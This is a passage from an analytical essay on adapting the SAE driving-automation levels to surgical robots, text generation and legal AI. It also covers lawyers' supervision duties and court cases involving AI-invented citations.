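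Because the medical scale leaves out operating conditions, it has no equivalent of driving's Level 4, which covers systems that need no supervision within narrow limits. It goes straight from a supervised robot to a "robotic surgeon", which Yang and colleagues said could be read as one able to do everything a general surgeon does. A pacemaker senses the heartbeat, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved, and Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put pacemakers at Level 5 "in all but name". But a pacemaker does one job in one organ, so in driving terms it is much closer to the airport shuttle on its enclosed track, at Level 4.

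### Bone and bowel

Operations differ in which of the six conditions they meet. In one kind of joint replacement, the surgeon approves a plan based on scans, and a robot then mills a cavity in the bone to fit the implant while she watches. The task has a clear beginning and end. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so the robot can work from a map. If something goes wrong, the cutter can stop and withdraw, and a surgeon who knows the manual operation can finish it. She can also see whether the implant fits before she closes the wound, although a slight misalignment might not cause trouble for years.

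Surgery to join two ends of bowel clearly lacks two things that driving easily provides, a safe stop and an early sign of error. Stopping halfway leaves the patient with an open bowel, and a join that looks sound may leak days later, when nobody is monitoring the robot any more. The surgery's conditions are also harder to detect, because soft tissue moves and changes shape. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, a research review by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, describes planning for these changes as an open challenge.

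Surgery does have a person who can take over. According to Wu and colleagues, a robot called STAR has joined bowel in live pigs, with more consistent and accurate stitches than those made manually or with robotic assistance. A surgeon confirmed the plan, supervised and could step in. At least for now, a surgeon at the table is better prepared to take over than a Level 3 driver who is reading a magazine. Yang and colleagues warn that basic surgical skills may decline as robots do more of the work. If that happens, this advantage could shrink as the robots improve. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators.

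### Counting the robots

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a revised version of the medical scale to classify the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 such robots.

| Level | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 13 |
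| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. All three do narrow jobs with natural stopping points, such as between hairs. Three robots are weak evidence, but they roughly match what one would expect from the six conditions.

Lee and colleagues complain that existing classifications carry "legacy constructs" from industrial robots and cars. They rewrote the levels to describe the surgeon's role more fully, but kept six levels and most of the names. They moved remotely operated robots from Level 0 to Level 1, which leaves Level 0 for surgery without a robot. They also rate each robot by the highest level it can reach. SAE International rates the feature that is switched on, so its method would give a Level 3 robot a lower level when a surgeon uses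 it as a simple tool.

Lee and colleagues' Level 4 for surgical robots shows how hard it is to do without a safe stop. The robot proposes a plan, and the surgeon approves it and supervises. If the robot becomes too uncertain to guarantee safety, it may ask the surgeon to step in, but it must be able to complete the operation if she doesn't. It would then have to keep operating when it can no longer guarantee safety, whereas a car could park. Lee and colleagues seem to have wanted to keep SAE's rule that a Level 4 system never depends on a person, and in surgery the only way to do that is to require the robot to finish.

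Raters also disagree about robots already in use. Attanasio and colleagues put the da Vinci, a remotely operated robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements, at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at Level 1. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* describes the commercial platforms in its overview as "all of them possessing no autonomy", but they include AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled water jet and which Lee and colleagues rate at Level 2. Lee and colleagues put bone-milling robots at Level 3 because the system generates the plan that the surgeon approves. Gumbs and colleagues put them at Level 4 because the machine does the cutting. A strict reader of the 2017 editorial could defend Level 2, since the surgeon starts a set task and monitors it. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since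 2015, to emphasise that none of these devices has any autonomy.

The review *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a six-grade scale, derived from the one for vehicles, in which Level 3 is "supervised autonomy". In driving, however, Level 3 is the first level at which the person may stop supervising.

Disagreements like these matter more if money depends on the answer. Most surgical robots reach the American market through a procedure that compares them with an existing device. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that found this route cost about $31 million on average, compared with $94 million for the stricter route for high-risk devices. Lee and colleagues report speculation that Levels 4 and 5 would have to take the stricter route. If so, a company with a borderline robot would have a strong financial reason to call it Level 3, and no test could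 settle which level was correct.

Comparing fields by level number is misleading. Attanasio and colleagues write that driving has reached Level 3 and is approaching Level 4 while commercial surgical robots remain at Level 0, and suggest that differences in investment and competition could explain the gap. Investment may well matter, but the numbers don't measure how far surgery is behind, because Level 4 in surgery is a different achievement from Level 4 in driving.

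The scale has nevertheless become a standard reference. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) observed that surgery had no universal standard comparable to J3016. A 2026 review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, called the six-level hierarchy a "regulatory and technical reference frame". Gumbs and colleagues use it alongside their own six-level scale, which rates how well a whole operating room learns from its data, and warn readers not to confuse the two.

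Lee and colleagues concede that the levels do not fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of training for robotic surgery, recommends declaring each automated function's operating domain, handover plan, failure modes, override rights and accountable supervisor, as well as a level number. Several of these correspond to things that J3016 defines but the 2017 medical levels omit.

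### Levels for machine-written language

Edwards, Perrone and Doyle (2020) applied the SAE levels to producing text, a task with no standard of success. Their three-page conference paper, *Transparency in Language Generation*, based six levels on J3016 so that readers could tell to what extent a machine had produced a text. They believed that the SAE levels keep marketing from misleading consumers, but carmakers' experience hardly supports this.

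At Level 0, a person writes everything, perhaps with a spell checker. Level 1 covers telephone menus and simple chatbots that follow a script. At Level 2, people and software share the work, as when a program fills gaps in human-written templates. At Level 3, the software writes and a person selects. For example, the journalist Tom Standage interviewed the language model GPT-2 for *The Economist*, received several answers to each question and chose which to publish. At Level 4, software produces language in one domain without supervision, as in a text adventure game that GPT-2 improvised. At Level 5, it can do so in any domain.

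At Level 3, the person's role again differs from a driver's. Standage had to read every answer, whereas a Level 3 driver may ignore the road until the car asks her to take over. The writing scale has no request to intervene and does not need one, because a writer can choose not to publish a bad text. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody reads the text before its audience does, and nothing in fluent prose signals that a sentence is false.

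In 2020, Edwards and colleagues described Level 5 as a long-held goal that nobody had achieved, and suspected that it might have few uses. It required one system to handle both practical transactions and open-ended conversation without modification. General-purpose chatbots now do this every day, so systems that still make mistakes have already reached the top level. A Level 5 car would have to manage any road that a typically skilled driver could, so people have a rough idea of what success means. For text, Level 5 requires only that the software write about anything. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that a level does not necessarily correspond to the quality of the output.

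The scale works better for its intended purpose. A reader can use its lower levels to work out who wrote a text and who selected it, but the scale would be a poor guide to whether anyone needs to check the text.

### The word the standard rejects

Edwards and colleagues kept SAE's word "automation". Yang and colleagues, their successors in surgery and Eliot all changed it to "autonomy" or "autonomous", as have designers of scales for AI agents. SAE International explicitly rejected "autonomous" as a term for driving automation.

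SAE J3016 gives several reasons for avoiding the word "autonomous". Researchers in robotics and AI have long used it for systems that have the ability and authority to make decisions independently. Casual use then stretched it to cover everything a system does, until it meant roughly the same as "automated". This broader use hides whether a vehicle depends on outside sources, for data or other help, in which case SAE International would call it "cooperative". In law, autonomy means self-government, but even the most advanced driving systems follow their algorithms and their users' commands. People also disagree about where autonomy begins. Some reserve the word for Level 5, others use it at every level, and some American state laws apply it from about Level 3.

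Researchers disagree about surgical robots partly because they define autonomy differently. Attanasio and colleagues call a system automatic if its behaviour is completely predictable, and autonomous only if it can plan how to handle large changes. Gumbs and colleagues count programmed action as autonomy, as long as a machine carries it out. A robot that follows a fixed milling plan could therefore be Level 0 under Attanasio's definition and Level 4 under Gumbs's.

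SAE International discourages the word "control" because engineers, lawyers and ordinary drivers mean different things by it. The medical scale, however, distinguishes its Levels 1 and 2 by whether the operator has "continuous" or "discrete" control.

A designer who borrows the levels would benefit from borrowing their vocabulary too. The word "automation" leads people to ask what is automated. People can call a robot or a program "autonomous" without naming any task, so a scale built on that word can leave out the task's boundary without anyone noticing.

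## How the levels were adapted to legal reasoning

Lance Eliot proposed "autonomous levels" for legal software in August 2020. He is chief AI scientist at Techbrium, and around that time he was also a fellow at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. In a column for the *Law Gazette*, a British legal publication, he complained that the term "robo-lawyer" had no agreed meaning, so vendors could attach it to almost anything. Lawyers took it as a threat to their jobs, and the public took it as a promise of advice as good as a lawyer's.

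The 2020 paper proposes a scale for "AI legal reasoning", roughly software that works out how the law applies to a set of facts. Eliot wanted scholars to use it to assess progress, and practising lawyers to use it to separate what products had achieved from what their makers hoped they would do. He set ten design criteria, aimed for a "sound and parsimonious" scale, and held that levels of autonomy should not depend on a particular technique. The scale has seven levels, one more than SAE's.

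| Level and name | Eliot's examples | Status in 2020, according to Eliot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Work by hand, on paper | In use by default |
| 1, simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Widely in use |
| 2, advanced assistance | Searches in everyday language, machine learning that predicts the outcome of cases | Some in use |
| 3, semi-autonomous | Machine learning, or rules written down by experts, used for legal reasoning | Mostly prototypes and research |
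| 4, domain autonomous | Software versed in one legal domain | None yet |
| 5, fully autonomous | Software versed in every legal domain | None yet |
| 6, superhuman autonomous | Software that exceeds human legal reasoning | Indeterminate |

Software at Levels 1 to 3 assists a lawyer, and at Level 4 and above it acts as a legal adviser. In an article for Robotics Law Journal, Eliot rated most legal technology of the time at Level 1 and thought products with genuine AI additions might reach Level 2.

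### What Eliot kept and what he dropped

Eliot followed SAE in numbering his levels from zero, limiting Level 4 to particular domains, removing that limit at Level 5, and ruling out fractional levels, but he left out more important parts of SAE's scheme.

Eliot's scale has no equivalent of the dynamic driving task, a single task with an agreed boundary. His examples include storing documents, searching them, predicting judgments and reasoning about the law, which are different jobs. A word processor is Level 1 on his scale although it does no legal reasoning. By the logic of J3016, a lawyer using one would still be at Level 0, like a driver whose car warns her of vehicles in her blind spot.

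Level 3 changed the most. Eliot replaced the fallback-ready user with the word "semi-autonomous", which leaves unclear whether the lawyer must check everything or can wait for the software to ask for help. He makes the meaning harder to guess in the *Robotics Law Journal* article by using the same word for a Tesla on Autopilot, which he correctly puts at SAE Level 2, where the driver must watch constantly.

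Level 6 has no counterpart in J3016. Eliot observes that the SAE scale stops at human driving ability, and that some critics want SAE to add a superhuman level too. But a Level 5 car that drove far better than any person would still be Level 5, because its user already has no driving left to hand over. A higher level makes sense only on a scale that ranks how well the system performs.

Level 6, the superhuman level, is awkward even as a rank. Eliot placed it above Level 5, which already covers every legal domain, so a program that beat every human expert at trade mark searches but could do nothing else would be Level 4, the same as one that did those searches adequately. Eliot seems to have decided the level was unnecessary. In *Practical Use Of Generative AI For Legal Services And Law Practices* (2023), he listed six levels, from 0 to 5, and did not mention a superhuman one.

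SAE International has not extended J3016 to the wider use that Eliot read into the standard's aims. The September 2026 edition, which replaced the 2021 edition, still covers only motor vehicles on roads.

It also moves away from the kind of label that Eliot copied. SAE's list of levels no longer uses the terms "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full". Level 2 is now driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary", and Level 3 is automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". SAE warns that these descriptors are not the definitions, but a person can learn from each of them what she has to do. None of Eliot's seven names gives a lawyer that information. If her research software is labelled "advanced assistance automation", she still doesn't know whether she must read the cases herself.

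### A Richter scale for legal software

In *Shedding Light on Artificial Intelligence in the Law*, a post on an Oxford law faculty blog, Eliot asked for "a type of numeric Richter scale" that would rank legal products by how much AI they contained. He imagined two vendors selling tools for e-discovery, the search through electronic documents for evidence in a lawsuit. If one tool were rated Level 2 and the other Level 3, a buyer could see at once that the second was superior.

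SAE rejects this reading of its levels. The comparison with earthquakes also depends on having an instrument. Two seismologists with working equipment will get similar magnitudes for the same earthquake, but Eliot does not describe a test that two buyers could run on an e-discovery tool, or say who would do the rating. He supports the scale with a maxim he attributes to the management writer Peter Drucker, that nobody can manage what they don't measure, but SAE's levels are assigned rather than measured.

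Without a test, readers have to assign levels mostly by comparison with the examples, and many of the examples are techniques. This is hard to reconcile with Eliot's own view that autonomy should not depend on technique. In the *Law Gazette* column, he considers an e-discovery package that used to need special commands and now accepts queries in ordinary English. He puts the new feature at Level 2. The feature is an improvement, but the lawyer still has to ask for documents, read what comes back, and worry about what the search missed. The upgrade wouldn't change the level on a scale based on how the lawyer and the software divide the work.

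Techniques also date quickly. Understanding everyday language was a sign of an advanced product in 2020 and is ordinary now. Software that follows rules written by experts is decades old, yet Eliot gives its use in legal reasoning as an example of Level 3. A program that uses a table of court rules to calculate the deadline for filing an appeal would therefore be Level 3 by technique, above a modern system that reads thousands of judgments to predict who will win. That ranking would not help a buyer evaluate either product.

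Eliot also suggests using the scale in research. Suppose a scholar tests only Level 1 systems and finds that they give poor sentencing recommendations. If she reports the level, other scholars won't assume that Level 2 and 3 systems fail in the same way. The name and version of each program would be more informative, though, since two Level 1 systems may have little in common.

### What Eliot concedes

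Eliot accepts that no firm line separates the levels, and relies on a test of reasonableness to decide where a product belongs. Lawyers are used to such tests, but a court deciding what was reasonable hears from both sides and can look at how judges treated similar facts. A vendor rating its own product does so without an opposing side or earlier decisions to follow.

He also concedes that there is no agreed way to divide law into domains. A vendor could therefore build software that handles one tiny subdomain unaided and claim Level 4. This problem is less serious than it looks, because the airport shuttle reaches SAE Level 4 in much the same way. Vendors can solve it by stating the conditions beside the level, as in "Level 4, for confidentiality agreements under English law".

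The harder problem is that legal domains overlap in ways roads do not. A tenant might ask a housing-law program how to resist an eviction without mentioning that she has just filed for bankruptcy, which in the United States often pauses eviction proceedings. Her case already extends beyond housing law when she asks. A lawyer would probably ask about money early on, and the program can stay within its limits only if it also asks.

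Some domains are easier to define. In the sponsored article *Pushing the Accelerator*, Seymour (2021), an executive of the contract-review company Della, compares standard documents to roads that keep vehicles away from other traffic. His examples are oneNDA, a common form of confidentiality agreement, and the Loan Market Association's templates for syndicated loans. Software can check whether a contract follows a known form far more easily than whether a dispute is "about housing", so a Level 4 claim for one standard form could at least be tested.

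Eliot also concedes that vendors might face liability over the levels they claim. A lawyer who stopped checking a product because its maker called it Level 4 would have an obvious complaint if it then misled her. The risk of liability might keep vendors' claims honest. It might also lead them to avoid the scale, or to advertise a high level while requiring users by contract to check everything, much as carmakers have done.

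### The case for the scale

A vendor that claims Level 4 is asserting that its software advises without a lawyer's help in some domain. If the vendor's terms of use require a lawyer to review every answer, they contradict that claim. Calling the product a "robo-lawyer" is hard to disprove because the term could mean anything. The best defence of the scale is probably that, even if vague, it gives buyers something to ask about.

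The most useful division on the legal scale is between Levels 3 and 4, where software goes from assisting a lawyer to giving advice in the lawyer's place. American states generally reserve legal advice to licensed lawyers, and disputes over what counts as advice are old and messy. Eliot's *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law* (2020) proposed using the levels to analyze those disputes. The idea has merit because this division separates roles, as the SAE levels do. But a regulator could use it without the other five divisions, and "assists a lawyer" and "advises the public" would be clearer labels than numbers.

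Shared vocabulary might also lower expectations to something realistic. In a 2021 company advertisement, Seymour wrote that buyers who expected Level 5 would be disappointed, and that buyers of Level 3 systems probably would be too. He applied the SAE levels directly to document review and didn't mention Eliot.

### One research assistant, two levels

Research agents of a kind that lawyers now use illustrate how the scale works in practice. *AI in law practice*, a guide from the legal-training company LawSikho, describes one that a lawyer sets up with written instructions, ideally 500 to 1,000 lines, covering her framework, warning signs, checklists and examples of good work. She then gives it the facts of a case and the legal issue. Suppose she has set it up for unfair-dismissal claims, and it returns a memo with the relevant decisions, the arguments on each side and a conclusion.

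One reader of Eliot's paper rates the agent at Level 2, an advanced form of assistance, because the lawyer starts the job, asks her question in everyday language, and has to confirm that every court decision in the memo exists and supports the point. She has to check because AI systems have invented citations, and courts have censured the lawyers who filed them.

Another careful reader rates the agent at Level 3. The agent uses machine learning to write a memo that applies the law to the facts and reaches a conclusion, which is legal reasoning. Eliot's example of Level 3 is machine learning used for legal reasoning.

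Both readers have read the paper correctly, but the Level 2 reader asked what the lawyer still has to do, while the Level 3 reader asked what the software can do. The second question could even lead to Level 4, since the agent works in one field of law and nobody intervenes between the request and the memo. If the Level 3 reader objects that the agent isn't autonomous when a lawyer must check its work, she has switched to the first reader's question.

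Under J3016, the level depends on what the design expects of the person, which would settle the argument. If the lawyer must check every memo, the nearest match is SAE Level 2, whatever the software can do. A reasonableness test can't settle the argument because both answers are reasonable. In 2023, Eliot himself wrote that legal technology with AI in it was at the border of Level 2 and touched Level 3. Della likewise called its product "a mixture of Level 2 and Level 3", depending on how a customer set it up and how far that customer trusted it. Both descriptions imply a fractional level, which Eliot's rules and SAE's forbid.

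Seymour suggested that lawyers should not need a client's informed consent to use systems at Level 2 or below, but probably should at Level 3 and above. If a professional body adopted that rule with Eliot's definitions, whether a client had to agree to the use of the research agent would depend on whose reading of the definitions the firm followed.

### A scale for lawyers that did not come from cars

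Lawyers have also borrowed a scale from OpenAI. Tom Martin, who teaches a class on generative AI and law at Suffolk University, used his Thomson Reuters Institute column, *The AI Law Professor*, to adapt five levels from what he describes as a leaked OpenAI memo (Martin, 2025).

| Level | Martin's legal version | Where he thought it stood in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbots | A law clerk that drafts and summarises when asked | In use |
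| 2, reasoners | An associate that works through conflicting rules and counter-arguments | Arriving, with models such as OpenAI's o3 |
| 3, agents | A partner that tracks deadlines, starts filings and adapts strategy | Early examples, with limits |
| 4, innovators | A lawyer that invents legal theories | Not seen yet |
| 5, organisations | A law firm that runs without people | Still to come |

Martin's levels include no domains, no fallback and no Level 0. They can be more concrete than Eliot's, because each is a kind of product that a lawyer might recognise. Martin does discuss supervision. He compares a Level 1 chatbot to a brilliant but unreliable first-year associate who needs constant supervision, and expects true Level 3 agents to need less because they will correct themselves.

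OpenAI's levels are a forecast of what AI will be able to do next, and autonomy doesn't rise steadily along them. A Level 3 agent might file a document with a court on its own initiative, while a Level 4 innovator might produce a new argument only when a lawyer asked for one, and leave her to accept or reject it. The Level 3 system would then have more freedom to cause harm, so a firm that relied on the order of the levels to decide how closely to supervise its software would be misled. Martin himself asks how anyone can supervise a system that processes information faster than a person can read.

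Martin counts OpenAI's Deep Research, which investigates a question and writes a report, among the early Level 3 agents. A lawyer who used it to research a point of law would have to choose between Levels 2 and 3 on Eliot's scale, as with the dismissal agent. Deep Research may therefore be Level 3 on both scales, on Martin's because it acts over many steps and on Eliot's because it reasons about law.

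### Few takers

Eliot's levels have circulated mainly through his own work. *Legal Sentiment Analysis and Opinion Mining (LSAOM)* (2020), one of a series of papers that restate the levels, refers readers to nine of his earlier works for the details. The MIT Computational Law Report also published a version, which its release notes, hosted by Stanford Law School (2025), present as a hypothesis about new standards. Independent use and sustained criticism of the scale are both hard to find, which suggests that most potential critics had no need to dispute it.

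Vendors have preferred to make their own scales. In *How Autonomous is Your Legal AI Assistant?*, Daniel Lewis (2023) set out five levels for contract review, inspired by self-driving cars. He believed the framework was "the first of its kind", but Eliot's had appeared nearly three years earlier. Lewis runs LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, and he put its product at Level 3, the highest level he considered available. Unlike Eliot's scale, his treats accuracy separately from level, because products at Levels 1 to 3 vary so much in accuracy that two products at the same level may need very different amounts of checking.

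James Rubinowitz, a New York trial lawyer and software founder, describes a three-level scale in *What are the three levels of AI for law firms?* (2026) and calls the top level "autonomous". At that level, the software identifies what a case needs, does the work, and queues the result for a lawyer's approval, so full autonomy on his scale includes a person checking the output.

| Scale | What the system does at Level 3 | What the person does at Level 3 |
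|---|---|---|
| SAE International | All the driving, in limited conditions | Takes over when asked |
| Eliot | Some legal reasoning | Not specified |
| Seymour | Reviews familiar documents, such as confidentiality agreements | Still expected to give input |
| Lewis | Finds problems in a contract and drafts solutions | Reviews and approves each solution |
| Martin | Acts without waiting for instructions | Supervises less than before |
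| Rubinowitz | Starts and completes the work | Approves the result |

A law firm that asked suppliers for "a Level 3 system" could receive any of the last five and have no grounds for complaint. If the firm wants to use a number, its contract should name the scale and copy out the definition, including the lawyer's role. Eliot's Level 3 doesn't define that role, so the firm would have to write that part itself.

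## Supervision and handover in legal work

Professional rules supply part of what Eliot's Level 3 leaves out. They make a lawyer who signs a court filing responsible for all of it, even if software drafted it. Whether she can check it properly depends on how legal work differs from driving, and the two differ on most of the six conditions behind the SAE levels.

### The six conditions in legal practice

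Legal work has no agreed boundary. Eliot's levels cover all forms of legal reasoning, so he has to ask whether a lawyer's adding up her billable hours counts as legal reasoning. The lack of a boundary matters more when a client doesn't know what her problem is. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers often describe their claims in everyday words or rely on popular misconceptions, and that an AI system may build on a mistaken premise. Software that starts from the client's question skips a large part of a lawyer's job, which is working out the right question.

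Lawyers and software can divide legal work by stage, whereas drivers and automated systems divide controls that operate simultaneously. Software can find cases and draft an argument, and the lawyer can choose the strategy and check the results. These stages are not fully separate, because a lawyer who hasn't read the cases is badly placed to choose the strategy.

In legal work, operating conditions are hard to define and harder for software to detect. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. They did well on settled contract principles and older case law but made mistakes on a statute that had changed in 2018, and their rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7%. A driving system can detect that it has left the motorway, but these models often answered just as confidently when they had, in effect, left the conditions in which they worked.

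Lawyers are qualified to take over from an AI tool and usually have time to do it. A Level 3 driver may have ten seconds, while a lawyer can review a draft brief when ready. Many users of legal AI are not lawyers, though. Drivers need a licence, but courts generally let people represent themselves, and most who do have no legal training.

The last two conditions are a safe place to stop and errors that soon become apparent. Legal work only sometimes has a safe place to stop. A badly drafted contract clause does no harm until the parties disagree about it, perhaps years later. Errors in court filings can surface sooner because the other side has a reason to look for them. Driving lacks this safeguard, and in law it fails if the other side has no lawyer or never responds.

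The weak point is the review of the software's work. Suppose a brief cites 30 authorities. Checking that they exist takes perhaps a minute each, or half an hour in total. Checking that each one supports the sentence it follows means reading it, which takes five hours at ten minutes each. If the software gets 99% of citations right and its errors are independent, about 26% of such briefs will contain at least one wrong citation. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors reduces that to about 3%, but one who checks only that the cases exist will miss every real case that the software has misdescribed.

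*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the subtler defect of citing a real case that does not support the claim deserves as much attention as citing an invented one. The real case may come from the wrong jurisdiction, be out of date, or concern a different stage of a lawsuit.

In a car, one person at a time is responsible for driving or taking over. A court filing may pass through a junior who drafts it, a partner who signs it and a local lawyer who submits it, and each can assume that another has checked it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief that cited nonexistent authorities generated by AI. In November 2026, about a year after the filing, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The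 third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. There had been time to check the brief earlier, but little remained when he received it.

### Stopping safely

The nearest legal equivalents of a car's minimal risk condition are declining to file, asking the court for more time, and referring the client to a lawyer who can do the work.

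Whether a pause is safe can depend on which side the client is on. A creditor in England generally has six years to sue over an unpaid invoice, so a program that stops and waits for a lawyer usually does her little harm. Once sued, the debtor has 14 days to respond after receiving the details of the claim, or 28 if he first acknowledges it. If his program is still waiting for a lawyer when the deadline passes, the creditor can ask for judgment without a hearing, and he may lose the case.

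Extensions help only if the court has the power to grant them. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a judge mistakenly gave a prisoner 17 days to file an appeal when the rules allowed 14. The prisoner filed within the 17 days, but the US Supreme Court held that he was too late. When a deadline is close and the court cannot extend it, the safest course may be to file a short, cautious document and amend it later if the court allows.

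Referral to another lawyer also takes time, because the new lawyer has to read the file and a lawyer acting in a case may need the court's permission to leave it. A designer could let a legal program stop by itself only when no deadline is near, and otherwise require it to alert a named person. The program would then have to track deadlines, which can depend on facts such as the day a letter arrived.

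Once an error is in front of a judge, the closest thing to a safe state is a prompt and complete correction. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court indicated that they might have fared better if their first correction had disclosed the use of AI. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in his brief did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. A Delaware court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

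### Who answers for the work

The American Bar Association, a voluntary body whose Model Rules of Professional Conduct most states have adapted, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI and creates no new ones.

| Model Rule | What it means for a lawyer who uses generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Understand what the tool can and cannot do, and verify its output as far as the task requires |
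| 1.4, communication | Tell the client if she asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision |
| 1.5, fees | When billing by the hour, charge for the time actually spent |
| 1.6, confidentiality | Get informed consent before putting a client's information into a tool that learns from it |
| 3.1 and 3.3, claims and candour | Make no baseless arguments, and correct false statements to a court |
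| 5.1 and 5.3, supervision | If managing others, set clear policies and train staff |

The opinion is advisory and does not bind courts, but state bars have published similar guidance. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists documents from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina that all direct lawyers to understand the tools before using them for clients, which makes ignorance a weak defence. In federal courts, anyone who signs a filing, including people representing themselves, certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law.

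Some courts have added their own rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 state rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that they are accurately cited is the part of the review that takes five hours. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring an AI certificate with every filing but decided against it.

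English courts also hold lawyers responsible for supervising AI. In *Munir*, a tribunal warned that lawyers who fail to do so can expect to be referred to their regulator, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of such decisions, lists one invented case and four misrepresented ones in *Munir*. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), the large firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court by relying on AI search results and reported itself.

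A vendor's claim that its product has reached a higher level does not reduce the duties that come with a lawyer's licence and signature. When a lawyer told the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that he had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers, the court replied that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A carmaker can accept liability while its system drives, as Mercedes-Benz did. A legal vendor could promise to cover a firm's losses, but a court could still discipline the lawyer.

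A better tool can reduce the amount of checking, though. Under Opinion 512, the degree of verification required depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate need not always read every remaining contract. Her own test on that kind of work justifies the lighter review, and a level number can't replace that test.

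Skipping that test can lead to serious errors. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to the legal database Westlaw and checked its own citations. Eight court filings cited authorities that did not exist.

Licensing rules also make it difficult to sell highly automated legal software to the public. In the United States, a company whose software advises people without a lawyer's involvement risks practising law without a licence. England lets anyone give general legal advice but reserves the conduct of litigation for authorised people. A vendor can avoid the problem by selling to lawyers or by stating that its product does not give legal advice, but both approaches leave someone else responsible for the result.

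### What the courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, began his database of court decisions on AI-invented material in April 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

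Part of the fall may disappear as more decisions are recorded. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. The four 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 cases from earlier years. Charlotin must therefore have added roughly a quarter of those 940 after that count. Decisions from recent months are probably missing too.

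Some of the improvement is probably real, because more lawyers are using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms for the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Vaquill counted the American entries in October 2026. Of 1,492 cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Among entries that included a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000. Most entries did not identify the AI tool, but 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.

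In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 cases of AI hallucinations and fake citations by late October, including suspected and disputed ones. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of them to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, but warns that the figures do not show which group makes more mistakes. When he wrote about the first case in February 2025, he expected the technology to have mostly solved the problem by now.

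None of these collections gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI or how many mistakes went unnoticed. Courts also catch fabrications that no citation checker would look for. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony.

### How often the tools are wrong, and who notices

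In the best-known measurement of legal research products, published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested tools that search a legal database before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). UNC Law Library gives the rate of faulty answers as 17% to 33%. The tests date from 2024, so the rates for today's versions may well be lower. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports that errors vary substantially with the type of legal question, which limits the use of any single rate.

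*LegalHalluLens* (2026) gives newer figures for contract review, from a test of four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 510 contracts. The models got some of the content wrong in 51% to 57% of the clauses they detected. That is alarming for anyone who planned to rely on the output without reading it, although the rate does not show how many of the errors would matter to a client. The four results are too close together to help a buyer choose between them.

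*From Process to Evidence* (2026) proposes that evaluators report failure rates for each legal task, because a rate of invented citations that is tolerable in an exploratory memo is not tolerable in a filed brief. These rates would help a firm more than an automation level would, since the firm could use them to decide how much checking each task needs.

There is much less evidence on how well lawyers catch the errors. The Indian study also surveyed 380 law students, and those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. This fits the laboratory finding that people miss more of what they rarely see, and it suggests that people may check less as invented citations become rarer. But the students were describing their own habits, and the study's proposed next step is to examine practising advocates and judges. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures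 how many planted errors working lawyers find in drafts.

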